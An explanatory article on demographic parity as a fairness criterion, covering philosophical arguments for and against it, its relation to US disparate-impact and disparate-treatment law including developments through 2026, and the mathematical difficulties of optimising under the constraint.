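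Hedden also concludes that parity is not necessary for fairness, using an example in which both groups have the same outcome rate. People receive coins, each labelled with its probability of landing heads, and are randomly assigned to two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads if the labelled probability is above one half. Room A has 12 people with a probability of 0.75 and 8 with 0.125. Room B has 10 with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. Ten of the 20 coins in each room land heads, but the algorithm predicts heads for 60 per cent of room A and 50 per cent of room B. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it uses only the relevant fact about each person and ignores the rooms.

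Hedden's argument applies to other statistical criteria too. In the same example, the algorithm violates ten of the eleven he considers, including parity and equal false positive rates, which are 30 and 40 per cent. It satisfies only calibration within groups. His conclusion is about predictions, not the decisions that people base on them. A lender could use a fair prediction unfairly, and Hedden suggests that the remedy may be different thresholds for different groups, or reforms outside the algorithm. He accepts that a violation of parity can be evidence of unfairness somewhere.

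The gap in the coin example arises because the rooms are small. If thousands of people went into each room at random, both rooms would have nearly the same mix of coins, and the algorithm would nearly satisfy parity. A large and lasting gap between men and women, or between racial groups, shows that group membership and the relevant features are connected. Hedden says explicitly that real groups differ from his rooms in this respect, because race and gender are bases of historical oppression and influence people's features. His example establishes that a violation of parity is not unfair by definition, but it gives little guidance on a violation that has such a history behind it.

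### Outcomes that the records get wrong

Defenders of parity first question the premise that being right about everyone is not discriminatory. "Right" here means that predictions match recorded outcomes, and the records may be wrong.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision-maker cares about from what it can measure. A college might want to admit applicants with perseverance but have only a survey score for it. They describe two assumptions about how the two are related. Under "what you see is what you get", measured differences between people are close to the real ones. Under "we're all equal", the groups have similar abilities for the task, and a difference between their measurements reflects bias in the process that produced them. They show that a guarantee of similar treatment for similar people depends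 on the first assumption, while the case for non-discrimination between groups depends on the second. Data cannot settle which assumption is true, because the real quantity is unobservable.

The lending example illustrates the second assumption. Suppose that 60 per cent of each group would repay, but the lender's records wrongly mark half of group 2's good borrowers as defaulters. The recorded repayment rates are then 60 and 30 per cent, as before. A rule that approves exactly the people who would repay satisfies parity, but measured against the records it is wrong about 30 per cent of group 2. These errors are the 30 points in Zhao and Gordon's bound. The bound still holds, but here the errors are disagreements with incorrect records, and an accurate rule has to disagree with those records.

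This supports equal approval rates but does not show whom to approve. A lender with only the records may be unable to tell the wrongly marked borrowers from the real defaulters. Approving a random 60 per cent of group 2 would also meet the parity requirement. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity where flawed or biased measurement makes the outcome untrustworthy, but warns that it misleads where the outcome rates really differ.

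Parity is harder to justify when the data are accurate but the outcomes they record result from injustice. Suppose past discrimination has left group 2 with less savings, so that its members really do default more often. A lender that imposes parity will then either refuse more people who would have repaid or lend to more people who will default. Someone can still favour parity as a way to share out opportunities or to stop a disadvantage from passing to the next generation, but that argument rests on what society owes the group rather than on errors in the data.

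The origin of a difference in the features does not by itself determine whether parity is called for. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) offers two counterexamples to the principle that parity is called for exactly when such differences come from unjust social conditions or from measurement error.

Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, reexamined the arguments of Dwork and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues and found the case against parity "rather weak". He argues that parity has a distinctive role in thinking about fairness and needs to be balanced with other considerations. There is a logical reason to agree at least in part. Cases of careless selection show only that parity is not sufficient on its own, and adding a second requirement can answer them. Only the argument from the perfect predictor counts against requiring parity at all, and its strength depends on how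 much one trusts the recorded outcomes.

The conflicts with other criteria also depend on the difference in outcome rates between groups. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) starts from an idealised world where the sensitive attribute does not influence the features or the outcome. A predictor trained on data from that world satisfies parity, and the other group criteria no longer conflict with one another. The difficulty is then in constructing the data, because someone has to decide what each person's record would look like in that world.

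### Counterfactual fairness

A question about what a person's record would have been is a causal question. Kusner and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), built a criterion on it. Write Ŷ(S ← s′) for the prediction that a person would have received if their group had been s′. A rule is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group s, every other group s′ and every prediction y,

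P(Ŷ(S ← s) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ(S ← s′) = y | X = x, S = s).

The features change along with the group. In a law school example, a student's sex, race and knowledge all influence grades and test scores, but nobody can measure knowledge directly. A counterfactually fair rule can use a causal model to infer knowledge from the scores and rely on that, but it can't rely on the part of a score that is due to sex or race.

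Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness adds little to parity. To argue that a counterfactually fair rule satisfies parity, they assume that the latent quantity, such as knowledge, is independent of the group. The rule's predictions do not depend on the group once the latent quantity is fixed, so averaging them over that quantity gives the same distribution in every group. For the converse, they take any rule that satisfies parity and define its prediction as the latent quantity. Parity makes that quantity independent of the group, and because the rule outputs that quantity, its prediction does not change when the group changes.

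Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the second direction. A latent quantity in a causal model is supposed to be something in the world, and a prediction does not become such a thing by being called latent. In his example, a test score has a normal distribution in each group. The rule subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, so its predictions have the same distribution in both groups and parity holds. If someone's standardised score is 1, what it would have been in the other group depends on the correlation ρ between the scores a person would get as a member of each group. It would again be 1 if ρ is 1, but if ρ is 0.5 it would be 0.5 on average, with a variance of 0.75. No one observes the same person in both groups, so ρ can't be learned from data or experiments. The same rule with the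 same data may therefore be counterfactually fair or not, depending on ρ.

Silva points out that a counterfactually fair rule can still violate demographic parity, because it may use features that correlate with the group without being effects of it. Versions of counterfactual fairness that forbid only some causal paths from group to prediction also have no simple connection with parity.

Silva is right about the general claim, and Rosenblatt and Witter concede that parity need not give counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed in advance. Their construction works because the designer chooses the model afterwards. It is still a useful warning that a designer who is free to invent the causal model can present any rule that satisfies parity as counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter also found, in experiments on law school data and two other datasets, that two simple parity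 methods did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objects that one of those three, as they implemented it, only drops the protected attribute, which is the approach that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

### Parity among comparable people

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, found a more exact connection. Their model has a latent ability V that is independent of the group. Ability and group together influence the features, along with chance events such as a noisy neighbour on the night before an exam. Changing a person's group in this model means keeping V and drawing the chance events afresh. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to parity at every level of ability:

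P(f(X, S) ≤ t | V = v, S = s) = P(f(X, S) ≤ t | V = v, S = s′) for all t, v, s and s′.

Since ability has the same distribution in every group, a rule that satisfies parity at each ability level v also satisfies ordinary parity, as averaging over v shows. The converse is false. Suppose half of each group has high ability, and a college admits only the high-ability half of group 1 and only the low-ability half of group 2. This satisfies ordinary parity but violates the conditional version as badly as possible.

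The most accurate rule under the conditional requirement ranks a student among those with the same group and ability, then assigns the average, across groups, of the predictions at that rank. To estimate it from data, Generali Lince and her co-authors divide ability into intervals and make the adjustment within each. Their theory assumes a known formula that gives ability exactly from the features and the group, which is a strong assumption for most real applications.

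Conditional parity can also use a recorded feature L in place of the latent quantity V. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends this version, conditional statistical parity, where some other consideration is relevant to the decision. Suppose types A and B in the four-type example have a degree and types C and D do not. An employer who accepts 80 per cent of graduates and 20 per cent of non-graduates in both groups satisfies parity conditional on having a degree. Overall, though, the employer accepts 62 per cent of group 1 and 38 per cent of group 2, because 70 per cent of group 1 have degrees, compared with 30 per cent of group 2.

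What the condition requires depends on the choice of L. It is ordinary parity if L is empty and equalised odds if L is the outcome Y. If L contains all the recorded features, every group-blind rule satisfies the condition, including the unconstrained rule with its gap of 20 points. Adding a feature to L allows differences between groups that arise through that feature, so someone who thinks unequal access to degrees is itself unjust has reason to leave degrees out.

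## Demographic parity and disparate impact in law

In US law, disparate impact is unjustified, disproportionate harm to a group from a practice that is neutral on its face. An example is a diploma requirement, which can exclude more applicants from one group than from another. US courts have had a test for such requirements since 1971. Disparate impact and demographic parity both involve comparing acceptance rates between groups, and technical papers often say that a rule with demographic parity "avoids disparate impact". However, disparate impact in the legal sense also depends on the employer's reasons and on the alternatives available. A separate prohibition, on disparate treatment, forbids some of the most direct ways of reaching parity.

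### Griggs v. Duke Power and the three steps

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), Black employees challenged an electricity company that required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black people at higher rates, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Court held that good intent does not redeem tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job (Teaching American History, *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*). Employers could still rely on a test that was a reasonable measure of job performance (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2017).

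Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a claim has three steps:

1. The complainant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer has to show that the practice relates to the job it is used for and is "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by identifying an alternative practice with less impact that serves the employer's needs, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

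Suppose an employer's test accepts 60 per cent of group 1 and 45 per cent of group 2, and the employer proves that the test predicts job performance. A complainant then finds another test that predicts performance just as well, costs the same, and accepts 58 per cent of group 1 and 52 per cent of group 2. The employer is liable if it refuses to switch. The second test does not satisfy demographic parity either, but the law does not require parity.

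The complainant also has to tie the disparity to a particular practice. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), an Alaskan salmon company's canning-line workers were mostly nonwhite, and its other workers were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough, because the workers had to identify the hiring practice that produced it. Congress kept that requirement in 1991 but allowed courts to treat a whole decision process as a single practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis. This exception could matter for a model that combines hundreds of features into one score, since a complainant might be unable to say which feature caused the gap.

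### The four-fifths rule

Title VII sets no minimum size for a disparity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, and three other federal agencies supplied a rule of thumb in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). An investigator divides each group's acceptance rate by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a disparity that needs justifying.

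With acceptance rates of 60 and 45 per cent, the ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, so the employer fails the four-fifths test. It would pass by accepting 48 per cent of group 2, which would raise the ratio to 0.8. Demographic parity for the decision requires a ratio of exactly 1, so any rule that satisfies parity also passes the four-fifths test. When group 1's acceptance rate is 60 per cent, the test allows a gap of up to 12 percentage points.

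The Guidelines qualify the rule in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not show adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may still show it if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying. A common measure of statistical significance divides the gap in acceptance rates by the gap that chance would typically produce:

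z = (q₁ − q₂) / √(q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, q₁ and q₂ their acceptance rates, and q the acceptance rate overall. If both groups really had the same chance of acceptance, z would lie outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5 per cent of the time.

| Applicants in each group | Acceptance rates | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
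| 100 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 60% and 57% | 0.95 | 4.3 |

The employer with 20 applicants in each group fails the four-fifths rule, but chance could easily explain the gap. The employer with 10,000 in each group passes comfortably, even though its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Deciding whether a difference of 3 percentage points matters in practice requires judgement beyond the formula.

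### From a rule of thumb to a metric

*Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman et al., 2015) turned the four-fifths rule into a definition for computer science. Under this definition, a dataset has disparate impact if the minority's rate of positive outcomes divided by the majority's is 0.8 or less. Software libraries for checking fairness later adopted the ratio, often under the name "disparate impact".

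Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that this definition reduces a legal inquiry to one of its parts. A court or regulator has to choose a population for comparison, select a statistical test, establish causation and hear the employer's justification. The four-fifths rule applies at the start of that process, and the metric omits even the qualifications that the Guidelines attach to the rule.

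The metric also uses a different baseline. The Guidelines compare every group with the group that has the highest acceptance rate, whereas the metric compares the minority with the majority. Suppose an employer accepts 50 per cent of the majority, 60 per cent of one minority and 30 per cent of a second, equally large minority. If an analyst combines the two minorities, their acceptance rate is 45 per cent and the ratio is 45/50 = 0.9, which passes. Under the Guidelines, the second minority has a ratio of 30/60 = 0.5, which fails.

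The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst calls positive. If an employer accepts 98 per cent of one group and 95 per cent of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.97, but members of the second group are two and a half times as likely to be rejected (5 per cent against 2 per cent). Demographic parity does not have this ambiguity, because equal acceptance rates imply equal rejection rates.

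In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court cited the 80 per cent standard when it concluded that the results of a city's promotion exams were enough to begin a disparate-impact claim. Watkins and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding because courts give more weight to significance tests. Their central point holds, however, because the city would still have had a defence.

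### Lawful disparities and unlawful steps

An employer can violate parity without breaking the law. If the test that accepts 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other measures skills that the job requires, and no equally good alternative has less disparate impact, Title VII allows the disparity. The statute also states that it does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in numbers. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions.

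A final decision can also satisfy parity when an earlier step does not. Suppose 50 per cent of group 1 and 75 per cent of group 2 pass a written test, and the employer then hires 60 per cent of the passers from group 1 and 40 per cent of those from group 2. Both groups have a hiring rate of 30 per cent, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, but the ratio of their pass rates on the test is 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67.

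*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a process of this kind. For promotion to supervisor, the state first required a written exam, which about 54 per cent of the Black candidates and 80 per cent of the white candidates passed. It then promoted about 23 per cent of all the Black candidates and 14 per cent of all the white candidates. The state argued that this final result, the "bottom line", was a defence to any complaint about the exam. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Title VII protects each individual's opportunities, and promoting other Black candidates did not help those whom the exam had excluded. The state could still try to prove that the exam was job-related.

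The Guidelines are more lenient. If the whole process has no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not examine its parts or take action over them. This policy governs the agencies' discretion, and after *Teal* it does not protect an employer from a lawsuit by a rejected candidate.

A weaker version of the technical claim holds if parity is required at every stage. If equal shares of both groups pass each stage, their final rates are also equal, because they are products of the same pass rates. A complainant then has no gap in pass rates to cite. But an employer would need parity for every protected group, and even then it could face a dispute about people its requirements had discouraged from applying.

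European Union law has a comparable concept called indirect discrimination. A neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Unequal acceptance rates can therefore help to establish a case of indirect discrimination, but they are not enough to decide it.

### Disparate treatment and corrections by group

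Disparate treatment in US law means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A group-aware hiring rule is disparate treatment in the technical sense by definition, and usually in the legal sense too. An employer violates Title VII if race or sex is one motivating factor in an employment practice, and cannot defend intentional discrimination as a business necessity. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for race.

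The 1991 amendments that set out the steps of a disparate-impact claim also contain a more specific ban that directly affects corrections for parity. They made it unlawful to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

If group 1's scores are uniform on 0 to 100 and group 2's on 25 to 75, an employer can accept 30 per cent of each group by setting cut-offs of 70 and 60. If the groups are races or sexes, the statute forbids these different cut-offs. The employer could instead convert each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group and accept everyone above the 70th percentile. This would select exactly the same people, but it involves adjusting the scores, which the statute also forbids. Methods that equalise distributions by matching ranks within groups adjust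 scores in this way.

The ban covers employment tests, so it does not apply to lending or insurance, which have their own statutes. An employer might argue that a score a model computes from CVs is not a "test". Even if a court agreed, the general prohibition on disparate treatment would still apply.

The two prohibitions can conflict, as they did in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white pass rate. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and discarded the results of its exams. A group of white and Hispanic firefighters then sued for disparate treatment and won. The Supreme Court held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence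 that it would be liable. The unequal pass rates were not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

This is a problem for using the four-fifths rule to decide when to correct a model. An employer that sees a ratio of 0.54 and changes people's results because of race may commit disparate treatment to avoid a disparate-impact claim it would have defeated.

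A group-blind rule does not adjust anyone's score by race, although a rule that satisfies parity without taking the group as an input is generally less accurate than one that uses it. The designer may still have used group data to build the rule. *Ricci* leaves some room for this, since the Court stated that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. Choosing features or training a model with group differences in mind, before anyone applies, is more like designing a test that way than like discarding its results.

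The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a group-blind model trained to equalise acceptance rates between races could count as disparate treatment, although it never receives anyone's race. The technical definition would not count the same model as disparate treatment.

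### The position in December 2026

The executive branch has largely turned against disparate-impact liability, but Congress has not changed Title VII. In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* discussed how existing requirements might apply to the adverse impact of selection tools that use AI. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Agencies have since been withdrawing the regulations and guidance that support such liability.

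The first large change concerned Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes with federal funding. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court treated it as settled that the text of Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, but agencies had long prohibited practices with discriminatory effects by regulation. The Department of Justice (2025) removed those provisions from its regulations on 10 December 2025 and announced that it would not pursue disparate-impact liability under Title VI against recipients of its funds. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change in June. *Sandoval* had already barred private lawsuits to enforce such regulations, so the new rules mainly end enforcement by the government.

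The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 on employment concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for disparate effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. In the Office's view, this works as "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate" and pushes employers to make decisions by race. Proportional representation among successful applicants is equivalent to equal acceptance rates, so the Office is in effect objecting that the Guidelines push employers towards demographic parity.

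The Office proposes a much easier defence for employers. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks would be presumptively job-related, and only practices with no plausible connection to the job could create liability. A complainant would also have to prove that an equally effective alternative with less impact exists. Under this reading, a test could accept one group at half the rate of another and still be lawful if it had a plausible connection to the job. The opinion criticises in detail the Guidelines' rules for validating tests, which include 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of study, but it does not discuss the four-fifths rule by name.

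Former leaders of the EEOC published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to a law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive. They also criticise the Office's reliance on a concurring opinion in *Ricci* by Justice Scalia, which no other justice joined. They could also argue from the statute's wording, which requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related. A presumption of job-relatedness would remove much of that burden. The constitutional question is still open, because the majority in *Ricci* expressly declined to decide it.

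The Guidelines were still in effect when the Office issued its opinion. By October 2026, a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported, but a proposal under review does not repeal them. More than one agency has a copy, and the Labor Department's was still in the government's online code of regulations in mid-June (eCFR, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978)). The EEOC's 30 June vote, which some headlines described as a rescission of old guidance, concerned separate guidelines on affirmative action.

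Rescission would end the four-fifths rule's official status, but Title VII would keep its three steps, its ban on adjusting test scores, and private plaintiffs' right to sue. A memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind courts. Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* reports that New York has written disparate-impact liability into its human rights law, and that New Jersey's regulations list automated hiring technology among the practices that could have an unlawful impact.

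### Montgomery County and the choice of comparison

Demographic parity uses the applicant pool as its benchmark, but courts sometimes use a different one. In an example from Watkins and colleagues, a court might compare the number of women firefighters in Brooklyn with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The appropriate comparison depends on the facts and the statute.

On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court accepted a case that depends on this choice. It concerns admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), students qualify for an admissions lottery through standardised tests, but those at more affluent schools need higher scores. Asian American students are concentrated at those schools, and their share of admissions fell after the district began to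 take school poverty into account. A group of parents argues that the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. The district calls it a colour-blind lottery.

The parents allege intentional discrimination under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, not disparate impact, and a disparity alone does not violate that clause. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights organisation, reproduces the question before the Court, which is whether the parents have to show a disparate impact relative to the group's share of the applicant pool.

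Whether a new policy disadvantages a group can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a group makes up 300 of 1,000 applicants for 100 places, and would get 45 places under an old policy and 33 under a new one. Its share of places exceeds its 30 per cent share of applicants under both policies, but it gets 12 fewer places under the new one. The change nevertheless brings the acceptance rates closer to demographic parity. The rates for the group and everyone else were 15 and 7.9 per cent under the old policy, and are 11 and 9.6 per cent under the new one. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher has risen from 0.52 to 0.87, so the new policy passes the four-fifths rule, which the old one failed.

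None of those figures shows why the district changed the policy, and a claim of intentional discrimination depends on that reason. The parents' lawyers argue that, under the applicant-pool test, a government could set a racial target, reach it by neutral means, and never have to answer for its intent. The opposite worry is that almost any effort to widen access reduces some group's share compared with the old policy. That reduction cannot by itself prove hostility to the group, so a court would need other evidence of purpose.

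PRRAC points out that the lower courts could still uphold the admissions policy even if the parents win on this question. But after such a win, an institution whose admissions exactly matched its applicant pool could be sued over why it chose the rule that produced the match.

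## Why the constraint is hard to handle

Checking whether a given rule satisfies demographic parity is much easier than finding the rules that do. Chzhen and Schreuder call the constraint "not particularly nice to handle" and doubt that anyone can easily describe all the functions that meet it. Finding group-blind rules that satisfy it is hardest, because such a rule must make the same prediction for type A applicants in both groups.

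### Errors add up person by person, but parity does not

The extra squared error of a rule f, compared with the best unconstrained prediction η, is a sum with one term for each feature combination:

Σₓ μ(x)(f(x) − η(x))²,

where μ(x) is the share of all applicants who have features x. In the four-type example, lowering type A's prediction from 90 to 60 adds 0.25 × 30² = 225 to the error, whatever the other types receive. A designer who cares only about accuracy can therefore choose the prediction for each type separately.

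Parity does not split up in this way. Type A applicants make up 40 per cent of group 1 and 10 per cent of group 2, and these shares are reversed for type D. If types A and D both receive 60 and nobody else does, half of each group has a prediction of 60. If only type A receives 60, the shares are 40 and 10 per cent. Whether 60 is an acceptable prediction for type A therefore depends on what type D receives.

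A rule's error is an average over people, whereas demographic parity restricts the distribution of all its predictions. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, trace the main difficulty of group-blind regression to this mismatch. A designer with access to the group can avoid it by first choosing the common distribution of predictions and then working out which rule produces it. This method is unavailable when the rule cannot take the group as an input.

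### The average of two fair rules can be unfair

With finitely many types, a simple counting test identifies the group-blind rules that satisfy parity, which this literature calls fair rules. For each type, subtract group 2's share from group 1's, so that d(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₂(x). The rule f is fair exactly when

Σ d(x) = 0, summing over all types x with f(x) = v, for every prediction v.

The sum is the difference between the two groups' shares with prediction v, which parity requires to be zero. (A more general form of the test covers continuous features.)

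In the original example, the differences for types A, B, C and D are +30, +10, −10 and −30 percentage points. The differences for A and D cancel, as do those for B and C. The only other combination that adds up to zero is all four types together, so a fair rule has to give A and D the same prediction, and B and C the same prediction.

Suppose now that the groups have a different mix of types. The table also shows two rules, f and g, and their average.

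| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group 1 | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of group 2 | 15% | 15% | 35% | 35% |
| Difference | +20 | +20 | −20 | −20 |
| Rule f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule g | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of f and g | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Both f and g are fair, because each gives a score of 1 to half of each group. Their average is not fair, because it gives a score of 1 only to type A, which makes up 35 per cent of group 1 and 15 per cent of group 2.

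Averaging f and g can create a dependence on the group that neither score had. Someone who sees only f, or only g, learns nothing about an applicant's group. But the two scores agree for types A and B and disagree for types C and D, and an applicant belongs to group 1 with probability 70 per cent if they agree and 30 per cent if they disagree. The average equals ½ exactly when the scores disagree, so someone who sees it can tell which probability applies.

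Averaging the two scores preserves the weak version of parity. Both groups still have an average score of 0.5, because equal group averages are a linear condition on the scores, and if two scores meet a linear condition, so does their average.

A set of rules is convex if every weighted average of two rules in the set is also in it. The set of fair rules in this example is not convex, which affects the search for an accurate one. Suppose the best unconstrained predictions are still 90, 60, 40 and 30. Each type still makes up a quarter of all applicants, so the most accurate fair rules are as follows.

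| Types that share a prediction | Most accurate predictions | Extra mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A with C, B with D | 65 and 45 | 425 |
| A with D, B with C | 60 and 50 | 500 |
| All four | 55 | 525 |

An algorithm that starts at the rule in the second row and searches in small steps, keeping to fair rules, finds no improvement. To reach the better rule in the first row, it would have to pass through a constant, and every constant has an extra error of at least 525. It could not get stuck like this on a convex set, because there any rule that no small step can improve is the best one overall.

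Larger problems have many more such dead ends. With ten types at +d and ten at −d, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair them off, and each pairing has its own most accurate rule. If all the differences have the same size, a standard matching algorithm can find the best pairing quickly. If their sizes vary, even deciding whether some but not all of the differences add up to zero is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem quickly.

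The set of fair rules is not convex, even when rules can use group membership. Suppose that all applicants take a test and nobody ties. One rule gives each applicant their percentile within their own group. Another does the same for group 1 but reverses the order in group 2. Under both rules, predictions are uniform on 0 to 100 in each group. Averaging the two rules' predictions keeps them uniform in group 1 but gives everyone in group 2 a score of 50.

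Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* that writing the constraint in terms of data typically makes the optimisation non-convex, and that researchers have often had to use approximations or specialised algorithms. For group-aware rules, they instead work out the form of the best fair rule in advance. Every rule of that form satisfies parity, so the search for the best one needs no fairness constraint.

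### A small change in the population can remove the fair rules

Suppose one per cent of group 1 moves from type B to type A. The shares of group 1 are then 36, 34, 15 and 15 per cent, and the differences are +21, +19, −20 and −20. These add up to zero only if we select all four types or none, so only constant rules satisfy demographic parity.

The most accurate rule from the first row of the table predicts 65 for types A and C and 45 for types B and D. It now predicts 65 for 51 per cent of group 1 and 50 per cent of group 2. Its extra error is about 427, compared with about 531 for the best constant prediction. Requiring exact parity would therefore increase the extra error by about a quarter to remove a gap of one percentage point.

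The new shares are typical. If we drew the groups' shares at random from a continuous range, the probability that their differences cancelled exactly over any selection of some but not all types would be zero, because each selection requires an exact coincidence and there are only finitely many selections. The earlier examples have non-constant fair rules because their shares are round numbers. So with finitely many types, a deterministic group-blind rule that satisfies exact parity will almost always be constant.

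This is a good reason to tolerate small violations. Generali Lince and colleagues say exact parity is often too rigid. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) makes a similar point about regression and proposes parity at a few chosen thresholds or ranks instead. Such tolerances also allow the rule with a gap of one point again, but they do not by themselves make the search convex.

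### Linear scores with normally distributed features

When features are continuous, there are no types to count, and non-constant fair rules are much easier to find. But a designer who considers only a familiar class of functions can still miss them all. Many scoring systems are affine, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, f(x) = β·x + b. Chzhen and Schreuder give an example in which every fair affine rule is constant.

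In their example the features follow a normal distribution in each group, with averages m₁ in group 1 and m₂ in group 2, where m₁ ≠ m₂. Within each group the features are uncorrelated, and every feature has a variance of 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 2. In matrix notation, the covariances are I and 2I. A weighted sum of normal quantities is itself normal, so the scores have these distributions:

- group 1: normal with average β·m₁ + b and variance ‖β‖²,
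- group 2: normal with average β·m₂ + b and variance 2‖β‖²,

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Parity requires equal variances, so ‖β‖² = 2‖β‖². This is possible only if every weight is zero, which leaves the constant b.

This result depends entirely on the unequal variances. If both groups had covariance I, parity would require only that β·m₁ = β·m₂. For example, if there were two features and the group averages differed only in the first, any score based on the second alone would satisfy parity. But a variance of 1.01 in group 2 has the same effect as a variance of 2, so this example too is sensitive to small changes.

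An affine rule with access to the group can easily satisfy parity by standardising each feature within each group, as the rule in Silva's test-score example did. Generali Lince and colleagues report that guessing a person's group from the features and applying the group-aware rule to the guess generally fails to achieve parity. People whose group the designer guesses wrongly receive the adjustment meant for the other group, so the two groups' predictions no longer have the same distribution.

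The affine score can still give a fair decision at one threshold. For example, a single feature might have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in group 1, and an average of 1 and a variance of 2 in group 2. A threshold of about −2.41 is then 2.41 standard deviations below the average in both groups, so it accepts 99.2 per cent of each. Any other threshold gives unequal acceptance rates.

A common goal in learning theory is a method that does about as well as the best function in a fixed class. In Chzhen and Schreuder's example, the best fair affine rule is a constant, even when the best unconstrained prediction is affine, so a method could meet this goal perfectly and still be useless. They therefore recommend first studying which of all possible functions fairness definitions allow. For continuous features, they construct a large family of non-constant fair group-blind rules, none of which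 is affine in this example.

### Parity depends on a population that nobody knows exactly

These calculations assume that the designer knows how common each type is in each group, but in practice the designer has only a sample. Suppose the true shares of the four types are 35, 35, 15 and 15 per cent in group 1 and 15, 15, 35 and 35 per cent in group 2, and the sample contains 1,000 people from each group. The rule that accepts types A and C accepts exactly half of each group in the population. In the sample, the two groups' acceptance rates will typically differ by about 2 percentage points, and they will match exactly in fewer than one sample in fifty. A designer who demanded exact parity in the sample would therefore usually reject a rule that satisfies parity in the population.

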